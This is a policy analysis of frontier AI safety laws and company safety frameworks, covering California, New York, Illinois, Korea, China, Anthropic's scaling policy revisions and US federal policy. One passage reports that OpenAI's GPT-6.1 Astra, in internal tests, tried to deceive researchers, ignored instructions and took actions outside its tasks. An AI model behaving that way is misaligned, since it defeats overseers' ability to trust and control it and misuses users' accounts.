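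The bill differed from the Seoul commitments most in who made the final judgment about risk. California's Attorney General could have asked a court to block a release by arguing that its risk was unreasonable. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million minimum, the first penalty could have reached $10 million.

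Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that the bill had met "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems could do.

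Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." The following year he signed a bill that required them, which can be compared with the one he had rejected.

### The law Newsom signed

After the veto, a working group that Newsom had convened produced a report on frontier AI. The report strongly emphasized transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and Wiener rewrote his new bill to draw on it within about a month of its release. Newsom signed the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It has been in force since January 2026.

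The main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things:

- the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies once its assessments are done
- how it reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
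- how it uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights

When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

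Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047, that it covered only large models, applies to SB 53 as well. Both use the same 10^26 threshold, and SB 53 excludes even more developers by adding a revenue test. Its requirements also depend no more than SB 1047's did on whether people use a model in a high-risk setting. The objection therefore cannot by itself explain why one bill failed and the other passed. The bills differ far more in their duties than in their scope, and the objection may have carried less weight once the duties were lighter, because a poorly targeted reporting rule does less damage than a poorly targeted ban.

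SB 53 does not prohibit companies from releasing a dangerous model. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care. In SB 53, "due care" appears only in the opening findings, where the legislature says collective safety will depend partly on such care.

But a halt clause can gain legal force indirectly, because SB 53 penalises a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, unless strong safeguards are in place. If the company releases such a model without them, the Attorney General can sue.

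However, the company can amend its framework to permit the release, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not require the company to get approval for the change or to wait before acting on it. If the company breaks its framework, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company required to publish a framework. The Attorney General can seek this penalty, but SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not provide for a court order to block the release.

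Legislators had also removed some stronger provisions to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covered.

### New York passed a halt clause and then replaced it

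In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act. Its one-sentence halt clause barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from certain causes. As in SB 1047, the developer also had to publish a redacted safety protocol, and the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

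Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's text.

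The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the original provisions with a close copy of SB 53. It removed the ban on unsafe deployment and the Attorney General's power to seek a court order. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

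Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it moved the act's starting date to 1 January 2027. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it on 19 December 2025, so New York's halt clause was nominally in effect for eight days in March. Probably no company changed its plans in response, since both chambers had already voted to remove the clause.

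New York did keep some provisions that are tougher than California's. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules for it, including additional reporting requirements. The final text prohibits large companies from developing or operating a frontier model in New York only if they have not filed a disclosure statement with this office and paid a share of its costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

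### Illinois added an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law follows the same template as those in California and New York. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, choose their own thresholds, and report serious incidents. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the Attorney General can sue over violations, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

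Illinois adds an annual independent audit, which California had considered and dropped. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits and the framework duty both begin on 1 January 2028. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier safety and no financial interest in the company. The company cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor receives unredacted documents, and it reports whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated, and how well its internal controls work. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

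The Seoul commitments did not require an audit. In Illinois, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company will find it harder to claim that it did when it did not. But the auditor has no power to decide that a threshold is too high or that a model should stay off the market. If a framework allows a company to release a model that helps people make weapons, the company can release it and still pass the audit.

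OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois. The companies are unlikely to write a different framework for each state, so the three laws may work much like a national rule unless Congress overrides them.

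### South Korea and China regulate without a public framework

South Korea co-hosted the summit at which companies accepted the halt clause, but did not write that clause into its own law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. An implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in the American state laws.

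Korean developers report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT and do not have to publish a framework. The computing threshold determines which systems the article covers but does not mark a level of danger. The minister can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it, but the act does not explicitly require a company to withhold a model whose safeguards have failed. A company that ignores such an order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), though the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

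China's main official texts on catastrophic AI risk are guidance. A national cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The 2024 text covers the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility of AI escaping human control. It suggests that the state register systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passes "a certain threshold", but gives no number. The 2025 version proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is, and how widely it has spread. Neither version obliges a company to publish a safety framework or to stop work at a preset danger level.

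Chinese officials can keep a model from the public. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. This check before release is binding, but it deals mainly with content and social stability and is not tied to the dangers that conditional scaling is meant to prevent.

### Publication survived more often than a duty to stop

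The table gives the answers to the four questions, including those in the two American texts that governors rejected or had rewritten.

| Text | Must developers publish a framework? | Must they set thresholds? | Must they stop if safeguards fail? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No | Not expressly, but the Commission can require withdrawal | The Commission, since August 2026 |
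| EU Code of Practice, 2025 (voluntary) | A summary, where necessary; the AI Office receives the framework | Yes, their own | Yes | The Commission, through the Act |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes, redacted | No; the bill set a standard of "unreasonable risk" | Yes, for release and most uses | Attorney General, including through court orders |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Yes | Yes, their own | Only if their own framework requires it | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
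| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes, redacted | No; the bill set a standard of "unreasonable risk" | Yes, for deployment | Attorney General; up to $30 million and court orders |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes, their own | Only if their own framework requires it | Attorney General; up to $3 million; a state office handles registration |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework duty from 2028) | Yes | Yes, their own | Only if their own framework requires it | Attorney General; up to $3 million; auditors check compliance |
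| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | No; they report to the ministry | No | Not expressly, but the minister can order a violation to stop | Ministry of Science and ICT; up to 30 million won |
| China's frameworks, 2024 and 2025 (guidance) | No | No; they recommend grading risks | No | Nobody |

Conditional scaling became binding law, the fourth step on the scale of uptake, but without its requirement to halt. Three of the five jurisdictions with binding laws require companies to publish a framework, but none has a statute in force that expressly orders a company to stop when its safeguards fail.

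Counting the three publication laws separately slightly overstates the evidence, because New York and Illinois copied California's template. As of December 2026, only California's publication duty has taken effect.

The history of the American bills is better evidence. In California, two bills by the same senator reached the same governor a year apart. In New York, one bill went through two versions in nine months. Both first versions combined a duty to publish with a duty to stop, and in both states only the duty to publish survived. This makes it less likely that legislators overlooked the duty to stop, since both legislatures passed it before the governors rejected it or insisted on replacing it.

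Europe is an exception to this pattern. The EU's code has an express halt clause but only a limited duty to publish, and it is backed by a regulator that can take a model off the market. Because the code is voluntary, the clause is not a binding duty to stop. But it shows that governments can give a halt some official backing without first making companies publish everything, so the American sequence of disclosure first is not the only one possible.

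Publication was easier to enact partly because, as the California and New York legislatures found in the laws themselves, the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice. Most of them could therefore meet a duty to publish by continuing what they were doing, while a duty to stop could have forced them to give up a product.

### Is a transparency law a sound first step?

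Supporters of SB 53 see it as a critical first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A serious argument for starting there is that testing was still immature in 2025, so a legislature that wrote a particular test into law might have chosen a bad one. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies' methods, and incident reports give officials the kind of evidence Newsom had asked for. Companies also have to be more careful about what they publish, now that misleading statements carry a penalty and employees who report a danger have legal protection.

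Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 isn't enough, contrasting it with the RAISE Act as New York's legislature had passed it, which would have given the public recourse against a company that released an unreasonably dangerous model. Under SB 53, a company chooses the threshold, judges whether its model has reached it, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The law may even reward vagueness, because the Attorney General can sue a company for breaking a promise to stop at a specific danger level, but has nothing to sue over if the company promised only to "consider appropriate measures".

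The objection is stronger on the decision to release. The state of testing is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, but not to let the developer make the final decision. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act avoided technical thresholds by setting a general standard of unreasonable risk and letting a court apply it. The drawback, which Hochul raised in her complaint about specificity, is that a company could not be sure before a release what a judge would later call unreasonable. Courts apply similar standards to other dangerous products, but they have had no practice with frontier models.

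A first step should also make the next one easier, and SB 53 does little to achieve this. It requires a state department to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. New York's new office has broader powers, though the additions its law mentions concern reporting and publication. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted agencies to have the power to set and enforce minimum safety measures. Without that power, officials who find a framework's thresholds recklessly high can criticise the company but cannot make it lower them.

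## Were the conditional scaling commitments kept?

The American laws require companies to follow safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. Most of those frameworks predate the laws and fall under the voluntary promise made at Seoul, so whether companies kept that promise matters even where a statute now applies. Checking whether a company would stop when its framework requires it to is much harder than checking whether it published one, which is easy.

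### Twelve of twenty published

The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with a framework and thirteen more that had promised one. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to fulfil every component of the pledge in public. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

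By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, including ten of the original sixteen. One of them, xAI, had a draft in February and released the final version in August. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that these include all three Chinese signatories. The other two signatories were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

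The count seems not to have changed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, still urged Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a framework. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, so it may have sent the AI Office an unpublished framework.

Twelve of the twenty companies published, which is a poor result for a promise that took little effort to keep. The result is better among the companies building the most capable models, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published.

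### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it measures them against a stated limit, which safeguards it uses, and who makes and checks its decisions. Each document was scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with lower marks for saying a company "may" do something than for saying it "will".

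Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied its peers' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from companies' choices rather than gaps in the science.

These scores don't show that companies broke their commitments. The Seoul commitments did not include appointing an executive risk officer or conducting an internal audit, and the researchers call their benchmark aspirational. They also graded documents, so a careful company with a terse framework would score lower than a careless one with a well-drafted framework. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

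The findings on halting development are more damaging than the total scores. Most of the frameworks qualify any pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Executives usually make the final decision, and OpenAI's framework expressly allows its leadership to accept any remaining risk. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If a framework requires only that risk not be "severe", outsiders cannot tell when its halt clause should apply.

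Some companies also measure their own risk against that of their rivals. Google DeepMind's third framework lets it justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Its second framework had no such provision. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. These rules give a company a reason to lower its standards when a competitor's are lower.

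xAI's case is the most troubling. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack capabilities, and in August it published a final framework without them. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers report test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. xAI could reply that a draft bound nobody. But it gave no clear justification for the change, and an outsider saw a model cross a line and then saw the line disappear.

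The White House commitments of 2023 had a mixed record too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple, which joined only in July 2024, scored 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

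A zero here means that the researchers found no evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures private, several signatories hardly develop models, and most of the commitments did not include publishing proof. But the study's main criticism is that the White House announced the commitments without creating any way to monitor them, and two years later the public still could not tell which ones companies had kept.

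The Future of Life Institute's index relies on expert judgment instead of a checklist, with seven reviewers grading nine companies on 37 indicators across six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute campaigns for a pause, and reviewer Stuart Russell signed its 2023 letter, so the panel was likely to be strict about promises to stop. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

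The Future of Life Institute raised its grade for Anthropic's framework from C+ in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to B- in the summer table, although in the meantime Anthropic had removed its promise to pause and the institute wanted it restored. OpenAI stayed at C+, Google DeepMind fell from C+ to C, and Meta rose from D+ to C-. With a single grade, readers can't see that a framework has lost its commitment to pause if it has also improved in detail, reporting and governance.

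### The shared thresholds never arrived

Ministers at Seoul spoke of shared thresholds, which would have left companies less free to set and revise their own. Governments did not agree on any at the Paris summit, and there is no sign that they have since. The EU's code and the laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which came after Seoul, leave the thresholds to the developer. In July 2026, Anthropic was still urging countries to harmonise their standards of evidence.

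Politics was part of the reason, but the task was also harder than it had looked in 2024. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching one of its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but it couldn't tell whether its models had reached them. On biological weapons, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If a developer with full access to its own model can't tell whether it has reached a threshold, 27 governments would have struggled to agree on where to set one.

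### How Anthropic's promise to stop changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best framework to trace through its revisions, because it came first and the company publishes a log of changes. It used numbered "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each a set of safeguards that a model would need if it were dangerous enough.

| Version | What changed for the promise to stop |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause training if it could not keep up with the required safety procedures |
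| 2.0, October 2024 | Promise kept. A general argument that a model is far from a threshold replaces preset tests, and the longest interval between full assessments grows from three months to six |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer commits to defining the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Promise kept. ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
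| 3.0, February 2026 | The unconditional promise goes. Stopping becomes a commitment only in certain competitive situations |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it remains free to pause in any other situation |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its definition of the point at which AI has dramatically sped up AI research |

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

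While that promise was in force, Anthropic seems to have largely kept it. In May 2025 it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, mainly filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, without waiting for proof that a model needed them. Anthropic also reported some lapses from the first year, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the risk minimal. The safeguards proved affordable, though, so keeping the promise apparently never conflicted with the company's business.

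Anthropic then removed its conditional scaling commitment before reaching the levels where the choice would have been hard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributes this to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that no single company could implement some of the safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest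 level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Under the policy, models are highly capable if they could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress in AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
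- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic expects and the one in which outsiders would most want a commitment to pause. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. METR's 2023 plan allowed an exception for reckless competitors only as a last resort, but Anthropic has made that exception the ordinary rule, with some conditions. If it relies heavily on the argument that others are just as dangerous, it must publish that reasoning and describe its lobbying, and its board and an outside trust must approve.

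Accounts differ on whether Anthropic broke its commitments with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

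The defence works for Anthropic's own policy, which did contain an escape clause, but less well for the Seoul commitments. Those let signatories revise their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic explained its change at length. But signatories also pledged not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold, and that pledge has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic replaced its unilateral promise with a much narrower one, to stop only under certain competitive conditions, and it is hard to see how that is consistent with the Seoul pledge.

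On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share offering that it had met the new version's threshold for AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. On 30 November, its chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The announcement appeared in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes principles for legislation and has a section on Anthropic's "voluntary actions" towards them. Anthropic thus held back models nine months after giving up its promise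 to stop, but the pause applies only to general release and Anthropic can end it.

### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI had made a similar decision two months earlier. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

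This is how conditional scaling is supposed to work. OpenAI also gave up something valuable, since GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

Little evidence suggests that a government commitment produced the decision. OpenAI cited its own standard, and neither report mentions the Seoul pledge or an order from a regulator. OpenAI had also adopted a safety framework within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, before the Seoul summit. The law may have had some background influence, since California and the European Commission can now both penalise developers, but nobody has shown that the threat of penalties from either affected this case.

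Ordinary commercial caution is also enough to explain OpenAI's decision to wait. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them and uses their accounts without permission, and OpenAI could easily wait because it had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that mainly endangers other people, such as one that excels at biology, when a rival is about to release an equally capable model.

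### When the company is its own judge

Both companies set the standard, ran the tests and announced the result. Anthropic does the same with the public goals that replaced some of its firmer commitments. One goal was to build an automated system at least as good at finding ways around the company's weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The claim may well be right, but Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself.

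It has arranged some outside checks. When a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, reviewers with no financial interest in the company must examine the report and publish their views. A third party also reviews the company about once a year, but only to see whether it followed its procedures. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.

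Adoption on these terms gets a company to write down what it intends and to defend changes in public. This has some value, because critics could identify the retreats at xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic only by comparing them with earlier texts, and a company that has published a standard will find it more embarrassing to ignore a bad test result. But the company can still change the standard when keeping it becomes expensive, which is the only time a halt clause matters. Governments that accepted the Seoul commitments as an answer to catastrophic risk got a statement of how companies expected to behave, which the companies have since revised.

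## How did national lead become official US policy?

Unlike the voluntary system, a government's pursuit of a national lead doesn't require it to ask anyone at home for self-restraint. The United States began pursuing one before any of the three programs had been set out publicly. On 7 October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the reasoning three weeks earlier, arguing that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips.

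Officials justified the controls by pointing to Chinese weapons and surveillance. They didn't argue, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei later did, that a lead would give American companies time to make their own models safe. Because the controls were binding law, national lead started at the fourth step on the scale of uptake.

### Biden paired leadership with a duty to report

Biden added safety duties a year later, when he signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The national security think tank CNAS, in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), described the order's goal as protecting Americans' safety and privacy while keeping the country's advantage in the race for AI leadership.

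The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied to "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could make it much easier for amateurs to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make their developers report to the government on:

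- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, including tests for help with biological weapons and for self-replication, and what they had done about the results

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later adopted. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to declare them.

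The order's requirement was binding, but it only required companies to report. A company whose tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen had to tell the government, and could then release the model. The order set no level of danger at which a developer had to stop.

Biden wrote that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead", and he defined leadership to include building safeguards as well as technology, and promoting those safeguards abroad, even with competitors. The goals of leadership and safety rarely conflicted in practice because developers' duties were light. Reporting takes a developer little time, so nobody in government had to decide how much of the lead to give up for safety.

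A year later, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) linked safety and national lead more closely. In it, Biden argued that American technological leadership lets like-minded countries work together to reduce the risks of AI misuse and accidents, and to prioritise vital research. But he did not propose using the lead to slow down, and he warned that the government would lose ground to competitors if it failed to act with "responsible speed".

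The memorandum directed the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, to try within 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release. The institute was to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether they could act maliciously on their own. Developers took part voluntarily. If the institute found that a model could do serious harm, it was to send its findings and any recommendations to the developer.

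In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the chip controls to most of the world. The diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers, with unrestricted access for close allies, limits for most others and a near-total bar for China and other adversaries. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. In CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Janet Egan called the rule's terms unprecedented and noted the backlash they caused among allies.

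### What survived the change of president

Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order that revoked many of Biden's. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials had 180 days to write a plan to achieve this. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

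Developers no longer had to report their training runs and test results to the federal government. In May 2025 the administration rescinded the diffusion rule too, before companies had to comply with it, and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed options ranging from a stricter worldwide licensing system to controls aimed only at places where smugglers operate.

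But the older controls on chips for China stayed in force, and voluntary testing continued under a renamed body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving the government access to models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, and many other leading developers joined them in May 2026. Trump had kept the chip controls, the main instrument for staying ahead, and removed the only part of Biden's policy that required frontier developers to report dangers to the government.

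### The Action Plan, pillar by pillar

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. In the opening quotation, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's introduction compares AI to the space race and argues that the United States should win because whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

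The rest of the text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three pillars. The first is faster innovation: agencies are to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, support models whose weights anyone can download, and push hospitals, factories and the armed forces to use AI sooner. The second is infrastructure, mainly quicker permits for data centres and chip factories and more electricity to run them. The third is foreign policy. The United States is to sell allies a complete package of American chips, models and software, and enforce its chip export controls against adversaries more strictly. It will also press allies to adopt matching controls, with tariffs as a possible penalty.

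Three passages deal directly with the dangers that worried advocates of all three programs.

America's AI Action Plan says that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI is to test frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers, and agencies are to recruit leading AI researchers to help. According to the plan, American models are the most capable, so their risks show what adversaries' models will soon be able to do.

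America's AI Action Plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It proposes a research program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. The stated reason is that the military can't rely on unpredictable systems when lives are at stake.

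The biosecurity passage is the firmest of the three. Companies that synthesise DNA to order could unwittingly supply a bioterrorist, so they can check both the requested sequence and the customer. Biden and Trump both wanted federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that did this. Biden had suggested that a supplier's own attestation might be enough proof, while Trump's plan calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Although Trump campaigned against red tape, his administration proposed a stricter rule than Biden's, though for laboratories and DNA suppliers rather than AI companies.

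The plan was not law, and CSET pointed out that its key measures were only proposals, limited to what federal agencies could do. Trump signed three executive orders to carry out parts of it immediately, covering permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and alleged political bias in models that the government buys. He signed none that day on testing frontier models, interpretability or biosecurity.

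### Who wrote it, and what they had been asked for

The plan's named authors were Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office; David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser in the science office, as the main staff drafter.

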